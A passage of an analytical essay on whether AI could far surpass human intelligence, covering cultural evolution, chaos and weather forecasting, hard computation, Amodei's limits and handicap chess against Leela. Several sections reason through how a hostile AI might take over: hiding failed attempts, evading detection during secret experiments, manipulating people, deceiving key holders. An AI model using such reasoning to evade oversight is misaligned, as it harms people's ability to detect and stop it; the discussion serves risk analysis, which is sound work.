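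Bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide, shows how a group can know more than its members. South Americans developed a long process to make it safe. A quick rinse improves the taste but leaves enough cyanide to poison people slowly, so nobody can easily tell which steps matter. When the plant reached Africa without the full process, people ate it badly prepared and fell ill. Henrich thinks the process evolved as families copied healthier neighbours, without anyone understanding the chemistry. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* argues more generally that many ordinary minds, inventing and selecting ideas over generations, can produce things far more sophisticated than any single genius could.

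Chollet applies similar reasoning to AI in a 2017 essay quoted by MIRI. He argues that most human intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions, and that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." If a powerful brain were enough to take over the world, he says, people with exceptionally high IQs would have done so. He concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain would achieve little more than a clever person does now, and that better AI would continue to come from civilisation as a whole.

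Human IQ differences and the lives of geniuses are weak evidence about what a mind with a hundred times the capacity, running a million times faster, could do. Yudkowsky points out that a complicated new ability usually needs many genes working together. If it needed ten, and half the population had each one, only one person in 1,024 would have them all (0.5¹⁰), which is too rare for natural selection to build on. Geniuses therefore have the same mental machinery as other people, slightly better tuned.

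Henrich's evidence is harder to answer. People with brains much like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years without farming or writing, so the brain alone didn't produce the gap that Yudkowsky describes. But brains still matter in this account, since a chimpanzee raised among books would not learn to read them. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* models how brain size, social learning, group size and lifespan evolve together, each making the others more useful. The culture reply therefore lowers what we should expect from one brilliant AI working alone, but it has much less bearing on a large number of them.

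### Whether copies of an AI could accumulate culture

Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, so a new model starts with more of human culture than any person could get from reading. The forum post *Limits to Learning*, which is otherwise sceptical of superintelligence, compares this training to the way people learn by imitation. After training, a population of AIs would have to add discoveries of its own.

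Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022) argue in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* that how fast a society innovates depends on how many people it connects, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much they differ from one another. AI copies would do very well on the first two. Patel suggested to Henrich that AIs could share everything they know without teaching it, and that humans would be like the isolated people of Tasmania compared with them.

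Copies of one AI model might lack diversity. They have the same blind spots, so a mistake that gets past one will often get past the rest. Henrich said that AI had great potential for expanding the collective brain, but worried about copying that is too exact. Many inventions began as copying errors or chance meetings, and wars, bad weather and epidemics keep forcing societies to try something new. A system that was too uniform might miss all of this. Henrich suggested keeping many different versions. AI developers can already do this by training models differently or giving copies different jobs, so uniformity seems to be a drawback rather than a limit on AI capability.

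A simple model by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describes a trade-off between specialisation and mutual understanding, where AIs might have their largest advantage over humans. Suppose a group has to master M fields of knowledge and each member can learn an amount b. If each member specialises in one field, they reach a skill of b in it but have little in common and find it hard to work together. If everyone studies everything, they understand one another but reach only b/M in each field, which is a tenth of a specialist's skill when there are ten fields. Human societies have to compromise, and the compromise gets worse as knowledge grows. For example, students without a PhD typically learn no mathematics from after 1900.

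An AI with ten times the learning capacity of a person could specialize in ten fields, and so could every copy of it. A group of these copies would have both skill and mutual understanding. The developer would also pay for the training only once, whereas each new human doctor or engineer has to be trained from the start.

The copies would still need a way to keep what they learn. *Limits to Learning* notes that artificial neural networks usually learn during training and not while people are using them. Unless somebody trains one copy's discoveries into the next version, that copy has to write them down for others to read. Writing is slower than sharing a brain, but people have used it to pass on knowledge for five thousand years.

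*Limits to Learning* raises a more serious difficulty. Culture grows by trial and error, and most of the errors happen in the real world. An AI that wanted to take over the world would have no examples to imitate, so it would probably have to fail a few times first, and people would notice. A large population of AIs could share the lessons of each failure immediately, so they would need fewer failures. Whether they could avoid failing altogether, or hide their failures, depends on how much they could learn from simulations, old records and small harmless tests.

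### Whether humans can already understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch has a different reason for doubting that AI could far surpass us. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be understood. His case rests partly on the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and a person with a pencil can follow the same steps. On this view, an AI could be faster than us or remember more, but it could not have an idea that people could never understand, and people could use computers to make up the difference in speed and memory.

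Even if Deutsch is right, his claim holds only "given enough time and memory", and those are most of what matters in a conflict. A person performing one operation a second would need over 300,000 years to work through what a current AI chip does with a single joule of energy. The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), by the writer Kevin Kelly, makes a similar point about universal computation, noting that in the real world time can make the difference between life and death. Kelly's purpose, however, is to show that silicon minds won't think like ours.

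In Yudkowsky's example, someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have told that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. A patient teacher could have explained it, but people facing a hostile AI would have to work out its plan without a teacher and before the plan succeeded.

Deutsch's point about tools is more useful to the sceptic, because a hostile AI would have to outdo humans using their own machines, not just unaided humans. This defence works only while those machines are about as capable as the hostile AI and do what people want.

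### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kelly mainly objects that intelligence is not one quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Squirrels can remember where they buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but nobody would say squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly expects AI to likewise consist of many kinds of mind, each better than humans at some things. In Kelly's view, engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each task.

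Chollet goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, a proof that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. But most of those problems have no pattern at all, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method that works well across the problems of our world, which has many patterns.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with coins. Suppose a coin has come up heads h times and tails t times. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

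(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as 151/227, or about two-thirds. A rule that always gives 73 per cent is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it adapts to any other bias. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only estimate a one-third chance of heads. An ideal method called Solomonoff induction would learn any pattern that a short program can produce, but no real computer can run it. So some methods are more general than others in a world like ours, and a method can be more general than the human one, but this doesn't establish how much more general a real machine could be.

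Kelly is right that nobody can rank all minds on a single scale. But an AI wouldn't have to be better at everything to defeat us, only far enough ahead in the few abilities that decide a conflict. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where acorns are buried, but that doesn't stop people from cutting down the forest. Kelly also accepts that machines taken together can outdo a person at every physical feat, though no single machine can. The same could be true of a team of specialised AIs at mental tasks.

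### The claim that human-level AI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that AI could never reach human level, which would put the ceiling for general ability below ours. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine and say that engineers will never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow.

1. The only way to build an AI with human-level general intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
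2. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain is a complex system.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

The first step is the weakest. Aeroplanes fly without emulating birds, and the best Go programs don't copy the brains of Go players. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject other routes to human-level AI, but evolution produced brains without modelling anything, which is a counterexample to the idea that a mind needs a designer who can model it. Developers of neural networks also work without such a model. They set up a training process that rewards good results, and often can't explain how the finished system gets them.

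The book also argues that machines will not master human language and that conversation machines are "doomed to fail". Chatbots have since become fluent enough for ordinary people to talk to them about almost anything, and AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that these are narrow successes, which they never ruled out. That may be right, but "narrow" then covers much of what educated people do at work. The extinction argument also doesn't require a machine with every human ability, since a sufficiently dangerous narrow system would be enough.

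### Limits close above us or far above us

Walsh's objection is the most modest and the hardest to dismiss. In 2016, Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that they would then improve at a runaway pace. Intelligence probably has limits, some set by physics and some that appear only in complex systems, such as the limit on how many stable relationships a primate can maintain. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are near such a limit, or that it lies far beyond us. Kelly makes the point more bluntly, asking what evidence we have that the limit isn't us.

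One reply is that humans built a technological civilisation soon, by the standards of evolution, after their brains reached roughly their present size. Bostrom infers in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started such a civilisation, since we did so about as soon as we were able to. *Limits to Learning* also holds that humans were simply first. If that is right, human intelligence is evidence of the minimum needed to build a civilisation but not of the maximum possible for a mind, and it would be a coincidence if the two were close together.

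Chess and Go give more direct evidence, since programs went well past the best human players. These games may be unusual, because a program can practise them millions of times. Even so, they are a second reason to doubt that the limit lies just above human ability, and Walsh's even-handedness seems to give a low ceiling too much weight. Walsh's doubt still holds for abilities such as strategy in war or running an economy, where we have no comparable evidence.

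### From one mind to a civilisation

Together, the arguments make it very likely that one human mind is well below the ceiling. Civilisation is harder to surpass, and only a few of the examples involve it. Yudkowsky considers a general rule that Chollet seems to need, which is that once civilisation has worked hard on a problem, no single system can get much further by itself. Deep Blue in chess and DeepMind's later program AlphaGo Zero in Go are both counterexamples. People had studied Go for many centuries and built schools, books and records of great games. AlphaGo Zero used none of these, and after three days of playing against itself it was better than any human.

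A crowd can also lose to a single expert. In the game Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four strong players. Yudkowsky concludes that people don't combine their thinking very efficiently, because speech and writing carry so little information between brains, and that an AI wouldn't need the computing power of a thousand brains to beat a thousand people.

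One game is weak evidence, and chess suits a single mind because nobody can give part of a move to a specialist. But most of what civilisation does, such as growing food, making vaccines and fighting wars, involves thousands of separate jobs, and much of the knowledge comes from people who deal with soil, patients or machinery every day. Go also has exact rules, so AlphaGo Zero could get all the experience it needed inside a computer. *Limits to Learning* gives this as its main reason for doubting that the same thing could happen in every field.

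An AI population might overcome the first difficulty by dividing up the work as people do, with better communication and no need to train each worker separately. The second would remain, because no matter how many copies there were or how fast they thought, they would still need facts about the physical world, and some experiments take as long for an AI as for us.

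## Limits set by the world: chaos, hard computation and the need for experiments

An AI could skip a slow experiment if it could predict the result. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the entire future. Real forecasters cannot always do this, because in some systems a tiny error in the starting facts grows until the forecast is worthless, and some calculations would take longer than the universe will last even if every fact were known.

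### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through a simple case. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand near the top of a pinball table, with a gap L of 5 centimetres between each pair. The ball rolls without friction and bounces perfectly, and the player tries to keep it among the disks for as long as possible.

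Imagine two balls heading for the same disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. The disk is curved, so they strike it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions, and the difference is at least d/R. Bouncing doubles that angle. The balls therefore leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other, and by the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk they are at least this far apart:

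L × 2d/R = (2L/R) × d = 5d

Each bounce multiplies the gap by five, so after N bounces it is 5ᴺ × d. If the balls start one atom's width apart, or 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces the distance is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 0.024 m

or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it completely.

To predict a thirteenth bounce, the player would have to know the starting position five times more precisely, and to predict a fourteenth, 25 times more precisely. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely adds only eight or nine more.

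Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit on precision set by quantum mechanics, which seems too strict. For an 80-gram steel ball, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, though heat and vibration would spoil the prediction long before that. But because errors grow exponentially, starting with ten million times more precision only raises the limit from 12 bounces to about 22.

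### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Weather is the best-studied real case. Forecasters have long believed that useful forecasts can reach only about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this belief to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Very small errors grow much faster than that, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect, so each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

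One experiment challenges the two-week limit on weather forecasting. Researchers adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts by GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, until the forecasts matched the actual weather as closely as possible. Errors at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and some skill remained at 33 days. But the researchers found these starting conditions by using the weather that followed, which no forecaster can do. When they used the same conditions in a different AI model, errors fell by at most 21 per cent, so part of the adjustment was probably compensating for GraphCast's faults.

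Китова (2026), in *Прогноз погоды на четыре месяца реален*, describes a study led by Wei Zhang at the University of Miami that puts the limit much higher. Sunlight arrives in separate packets called photons, with some quantum randomness, and its energy eventually reaches every part of the atmosphere. Zhang's team calculated that this randomness overwhelms any forecast after 129 days, give or take a week. An ideal forecaster might therefore see several times further ahead than we do, but could not predict the weather for a particular day next year.

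Practical forecasts are also extending past two weeks, although they become vaguer. Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, reports on a machine-learning method that corrects the errors of existing models. It doubled those models' accuracy at that range and, for the first time, did better than forecasting the average weather for the time of year. Judah Cohen of MIT, one of its developers, thinks the theoretical limit may have discouraged people from trying. Cohen is optimistic because the atmosphere keeps returning to the same few patterns.

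The European weather centre ECMWF now runs an AI model that forecasts six weeks ahead. On 29 November it forecast that most of Europe would be about 1°C warmer than normal in Christmas week. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that such a forecast gives a shift in the odds and is far from precise. It might help a gas company decide how much fuel to store, but nobody could use it to predict which day will be dry.

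AI weather models forecast very well, yet they show no butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four official versions of one such model, Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 1 to 24 hours. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere, with small errors growing fast, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small, fast events without picking up the errors that those events amplify. Leaving out detail that nobody could have predicted can therefore improve a forecast.

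### What chaos means for manipulating people

Heninger and Johnson conclude that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns wherever a system is chaotic, but not that it becomes useless. The long-run averages of a chaotic system are often predictable even when what it will do next isn't. Quanta Magazine's *The Climate Change Paradox* (2025), for example, describes climate as chaotic but climate change as simple and predictable. In harder cases, the averages themselves drift unpredictably.

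Human brains may be among the harder systems to predict. Heninger and Johnson suggest that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people and keep precise control of them for long. They caution that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or quite regularly, and that researchers don't know whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty into different decisions.

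Most manipulation doesn't need exact predictions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that plenty of ordinary humans are already good at manipulating others. A swindler who writes to a million people only has to know roughly what fraction will reply. Exact prediction would matter more to an AI that had to control one particular person for years, such as an officer who guards a weapon. Another commenter thought that chaos might force a weak superintelligence to keep renewing its influence, so time in the countryside could help the victim think clearly again. That would protect only people who can get away from the AI. Researchers have directly measured how persuasive AI systems are.

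### Controlling what nobody can predict

Heninger writes that "if you cannot predict what will happen, you cannot plan a strategy" that works consistently. His account of professional pinball players is evidence against this. They repeatedly catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper, mostly keeping it away from the disks. Heninger takes this as a sign that chaos limits skill. It does limit how well players can predict the ball's path, but the 12-bounce limit has almost no bearing on how many points a good player can score.

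A player who could touch the ball after every bounce could keep it bouncing off the disks indefinitely, with no measurement finer than a ruler allows. Each time an error of 1 millimetre grew to 5, the player would push it back to 1. Engineers routinely control unstable systems this way. Fusion reactors hold turbulent gas in place with magnets that react within thousandths of a second, without needing to predict what the gas would otherwise do a minute later. Fast reactions can make up for poor predictions, and AI systems react much faster than people.

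Controlling a chaotic system requires continually observing and adjusting it. In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one commenter said that chaotic systems can be steered, because a slight push at the right moment has large effects later. Others replied that the effect is lost once the pushing stops, and that somebody else may be pushing back. People who watch a situation closely and correct it often can undo a clever opponent's small interventions without being nearly as clever. An AI that planned to topple a government with a few well-chosen rumours would have this problem, since politicians, journalists and police also respond to rumours.

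Chaos alone doesn't show that a superintelligence couldn't plan much better than humans. If chaos ruled out such planning because plans need predictions, it would also have stopped humans from eradicating smallpox or landing on the moon. Humans managed both because the world also contains a great deal of order, and science finds more of it every year. Chaos would hold AI near the human level only if humans had already found nearly all the useful order. Nobody has shown this, and the new six-week forecasts are a small piece of evidence against it.

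### Calculations that take too long

Some problems are hard even when every relevant fact is known. Suppose a delivery driver wants the shortest route that visits a number of addresses and returns to the start. With 10 addresses, counting the starting point, there are 181,440 possible routes, which a computer can check almost instantly. With 20 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need nearly two years. With 30 it would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe.

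More computing power helps as little here as it did for the planner who checked every sequence of actions. A computer a billion times faster could check every route for only 26 addresses in the time the original needed for 20.

Mathematicians have methods far better than checking every route, but no known method quickly finds the best route for every possible set of addresses. Computer scientists call this worst-case hardness. It leaves a lot of room for success in practice, because it concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, and neither a parcel company nor an army would need the perfect route. One fast method guarantees a route at most 50 per cent longer than the best when distances behave as they do on a map, and other methods usually come within a few per cent. Researchers have even found the exact best route through tens of thousands of points in particular cases. For some other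 problems, however, no known fast method can guarantee even a good approximation.

Encryption protects information with calculations that are easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, extremely slow to reverse. A superintelligence might be unable to break good encryption by slow calculation alone. It would then have to find a faster method, steal the key or deceive someone who has it. Human hackers already rely mostly on theft and deception.

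### Why simulation doesn't replace the laboratory

The difficulty of computation matters most for technology that doesn't exist yet. In some stories about AI takeover, a superintelligence designs a new weapon or microscopic machine entirely by calculation, and it works the first time it is built. Physicists have known the equation that governs ordinary matter, Schrödinger's equation, for a century, but it is hard to solve.

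The electrons in a material all affect one another, so an exact calculation can't treat them one at a time. Suppose we divide space into a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. One electron needs 1,000 numbers to describe it. Two need a number for every pair of positions, which makes a million. Every further electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt, a sodium atom and a chlorine atom, need

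1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴

numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer with a billion times the memory could handle three more electrons.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the average density of the electrons instead of tracking them all, and it is fast because it simplifies how electrons affect one another. Its fastest versions can be wrong by a factor of two about the band gap, a property that determines the colour of an LED and how well a solar cell works. A more accurate method called GW is much slower, and it can still be wrong by several per cent for a crystal as simple as diamond. The table assumes that a calculation on 100 electrons takes 1 minute with density functional theory and 100 minutes with GW, and that these times grow by the standard rules, with the third and fourth powers of the number of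 electrons respectively.

| Electrons | Cheap method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

These computing times grow steeply but not exponentially, so a billion times the computing power would help enormously here, cutting the 19,000 years to ten minutes. The answer would still be an approximation, and a faster computer would not make the method more accurate.

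Sceptics about sudden AI takeover therefore argue that an AI would probably have to experiment before it could build a new kind of machine. Its plan would have many steps, each relying on an approximate model of the one before. It would also lack facts about the particular materials, workshops and people involved, which it could not work out from equations. Experiments take time and, like the failed takeover attempts that *Limits to Learning* predicts, could alert people. If a weapon had to work on people of every age and state of health, in every climate, the AI might have to test it on people, and unexplained deaths would attract attention.

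### Replies to the sceptics

The most popular reply is based on AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Calculating exactly how a protein folds is also hopeless, and for decades human approximations were poor. AlphaFold learned from structures biologists had already measured, and did far better than any earlier method. Perhaps an AI could find similar shortcuts elsewhere. Sceptics answer that proteins are a favourable case, because evolution kept the ones that fold reliably and biologists had spent fifty years measuring them. For a machine unlike anything in nature, they argue, an AI would have no such examples to learn from.

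Weather forecasting is another case in which experts put the limit too low. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, an earlier estimate was that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models now do it with about 40 years. The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, which neural networks don't do. A proof or estimate that something is out of reach often applies to only one method, so it is weak evidence that an opponent who can choose another method would fail.

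A different reply is that a takeover is a contest, so an AI would only have to beat its opponents, not be perfect. It could use existing weapons instead of relying on new physics. If armies and factories had already handed much of their work to AI systems, a takeover would need far less invention. These are strong replies to the claim that hard computation makes AI safe. They give less support to the scenario in which an AI succeeds in a single perfect attempt, because existing weapons are slower and easier to detect in advance, and because killing everyone requires more reliability than winning a contest.

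Recent work in materials science and biology gives some support to each side. Chemists train neural networks on large collections of quantum calculations to estimate the forces between atoms in a tiny fraction of the time those calculations take. Some networks learn from calculations more accurate than the quicker quantum methods, which improves accuracy as well as speed. In biology, AI systems propose new proteins that often work when a laboratory makes them. But researchers normally generate many candidates, make the most promising and keep the few that succeed. AI has greatly reduced the number of experiments needed for a success, and in some kinds of protein design that number is now small. Nobody relies on the first design for complicated devices or for anything that has to work inside a living body.

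### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a general way to think about such limits. Economists know that an air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Amodei wants people to ask the same thing about intelligence, namely how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and lists five things that would hold them back:

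- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a very powerful AI to predict much further ahead than we can.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and slow institutions.
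- The laws of physics forbid some things outright.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back at first, but he thinks it will gradually find ways around several of them, except for the laws of physics. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments might invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, and one that lacks data might design a better instrument.

Amodei's main example is biology, where he thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress. He believes that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The gene-editing tool CRISPR comes from a bacterial defence that biologists had known about since the 1980s, yet it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could be used for general gene editing. If Amodei is right, the delay came from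 a shortage of good ideas and had little to do with slow experiments. But CRISPR is an example picked with hindsight, because it worked, and we have no list of the neglected ideas that would have wasted ten years.

*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts slower progress than Amodei does, because human imperfections and existing institutions hold things back more than he allows. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* predicts faster progress, because humanlike robots could carry out experiments at least ten times as fast as an AI that has to work through people. Robots would save time on handling and paperwork, but they would not speed up a cell culture that needs three days to grow.

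Amodei's list is about AI used for benefit, and it changes if the AI is hostile. He notes that only a well-behaved AI would respect the human constraints. Rules for clinical trials, for example, delay a new medicine by years but would not delay someone who meant to poison people. A hostile AI working in secret would face other human obstacles, such as suppliers who ask what an order is for.

### Which limits would protect people

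Chaos limits what anyone can predict, and no future machine will remove that limit. This gives humanity little protection from AI, because chaos limits defenders as much as attackers. An attacker can also choose a plan that doesn't require a forecast, while defenders have to deal with whatever happens.

Extinction, however, leaves very little room for error. A plan that killed 99 per cent of people would leave about 80 million alive. Unpredictable differences between people and places therefore matter more than in an ordinary war, where killing 99 per cent of the enemy would be a complete victory. The AI could correct its mistakes by going after the survivors, but by then they would know about it. Whether they could hold out would depend on the method the AI had used.

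Slow experiments only cost time. A patient AI could accept a delay of ten years if nobody was looking for it, and the delay would help people only if they used it to find the AI or strengthen their defences. Secret experiments can also give the AI away. Suppose a plan needs 20 of them, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting somebody who can stop it. The chance that at least one does so is

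1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64 per cent. If the AI were careful enough to cut the risk to 1 per cent per experiment, the total would fall to 18 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why it would help to monitor laboratories and suppliers, and why better simulation makes an AI more dangerous even when it is far from perfect. They also assume that the AI has to hide. One that people had already put in charge of laboratories could run many of the same experiments openly as ordinary research, and the need for experiments would then protect us much less.

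## Handicap chess as a test of skill against material advantage

In a conflict with AI, humanity would start with nearly all the soldiers, factories, power stations and farmland, while the AI might have a great deal of skill and very little else. Whether it could win depends on how large a disadvantage skill can overcome, and chess is one of the few activities in which people have measured this. A strong chess player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting with some pieces missing. Programs are now so far ahead of people that even games between them are rarely interesting, so there are plenty of odds games. Ord points out that a perfect reasoner would still lose a sufficiently unbalanced game. This is certainly true of chess, since a player with only a king cannot win, so the useful question is how unbalanced the game has to be.

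### Elo ratings

The Elo formula, which gave the best chess program 98.8 per cent of the points against Magnus Carlsen, works for any two players. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent. Masters have ratings of about 2200, international masters about 2400 and grandmasters usually 2500 or more.

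Ord, in a comment on *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, suggests a simpler picture, in which each player puts some tickets into a hat and the owner of the ticket drawn wins. A player with twice as many tickets as the opponent wins two-thirds of the time. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the number of tickets, plus a constant, so every 400 points means ten times as many tickets, and every 120 points means twice as many. If a program gained 120 points a year, its Elo graph would be a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent would double every year.

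Ord thinks the number of tickets is the natural scale. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) describes the same two scales and finds them equally good mathematically, since they make identical predictions. Chess ratings therefore can't settle whether AI progress is "really" linear or exponential. Tickets make the effect of a handicap easier to see. A 1,000-point handicap divides a player's odds of winning by about 300 (10^2.5). In the board game Hex, a program with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two-thirds of the time, as a player with twice the tickets would. If chess worked the same way, a program would need about 300 times the computing power to make up for that handicap.

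### An amateur against Stockfish

One amateur, rated an estimated 1100, tried to find out how many pieces Stockfish 14 would have to start without before the amateur could win. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, was then rated about 3549. The Elo formula gives the amateur one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game.

| Stockfish starts without | Amateur's results |
|---|---|
| A rook | About 50 games to get one win, or 2 per cent |
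| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games |
| A queen | 9 wins in 10 games |

Players usually count a bishop as three points and a rook as five, so two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook. Yet the amateur did far better against Stockfish with two extra bishops than with an extra rook. A rook starts in the corner and is most useful late in the game. By the time the amateur could use the extra rook, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. An advantage that takes a long time to use is worth less than its size suggests, which is presumably also true of an army that needs months to mobilise.

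With an extra queen, the amateur exchanged pieces whenever possible. At the start, the material count was 39 points to 30, a lead of 30 per cent. After both sides had lost all their bishops and knights, it was 27 to 18, a lead of 50 per cent, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

Stockfish is the wrong program for testing whether skill can overcome a material advantage, because it looks for the move that does best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses to perfect replies, and Stockfish has no good way to choose the one that a human is most likely to answer badly. Its results are therefore poor evidence that a moderate advantage in resources beats almost any amount of skill. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps to run a rival program's odds games, describes a choice between bad moves in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024).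 One move gave up a rook, and another allowed a brilliant forced checkmate. A perfect opponent would find the checkmate, so a program like Stockfish gives up the rook. Kaufman would risk the checkmate, because even a grandmaster might miss it, whereas almost any good player can win with an extra rook.

### Leela, a program trained to exploit human mistakes

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is a free chess program built by volunteers, who also made special versions for odds games. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks at random can't lose in the long run, but can't win either. To beat someone who always plays rock, you have to play paper every time, and then a cleverer opponent could beat you with scissors. Leela takes that kind of risk when it retreats to avoid exchanging pieces, even if this worsens its position, and when it heads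 for odd arrangements of pawns that people have never studied.

Ordinary versions of Leela played poorly when they started with missing pieces. According to Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, they played as though missing bishops were still on the board. So the developers trained a new network on games that Leela started without a knight, against a program that imitates strong human players. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports that this network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws, in games of 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move. The best earlier result at that speed was by the program Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games against grandmasters and lost 10. The training taught the network both to exploit people and to play with pieces missing, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the improvement.

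Lc0 estimated that Leela without its queen played at a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. The amateur who beat Stockfish nine times out of ten when it had no queen was rated about 1600 for 15-minute games on Lichess, the website where Leela plays. Even at the bottom of Leela's range, the rating formula would give the amateur an expected score of only 9 per cent. Both programs lacked a queen, but Leela was built to play that way and used its remaining pieces far better.

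### Results against strong players

Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports the most careful test, held on 29 November 2025. The players each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, the slow pace known as classical chess, and could win prize money. Leela played quickly, on a home computer that ran up to 12 games at once. It started 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5.

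A performance rating is the rating that would have made the actual score the expected one. Leela scored 18 + 8/2 = 22 points out of 31, and its opponents scored 9. Their average rating was 2166, so Leela's performance was

2166 + 400 × log₁₀(22/9) = 2166 + 155 = 2321

That is the level of a strong master. The real figure may be higher, because most of the opponents were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings. Since the best programs have ratings above 3600 in even games, playing without a rook lowered Leela's rating by something like 1,300 points. It still outplayed most of these people, and everyone who beat it had a Lichess accuracy score of at least 97 per cent.

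The results are more startling in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Starting without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. This gave it a performance rating of 2909, higher than any human's classical rating has ever been. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players alive, lost 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela started without a rook and 14 to 2 when it started without a knight.

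The table gives the human rating at which a match would be fair, by Lc0's estimates except in the fourth row.

| Leela's handicap | Points behind | Speed | Opponent who would break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | Classical | Strong grandmaster, about 2600 |
| Rook | 5 | Classical | International master, about 2400 |
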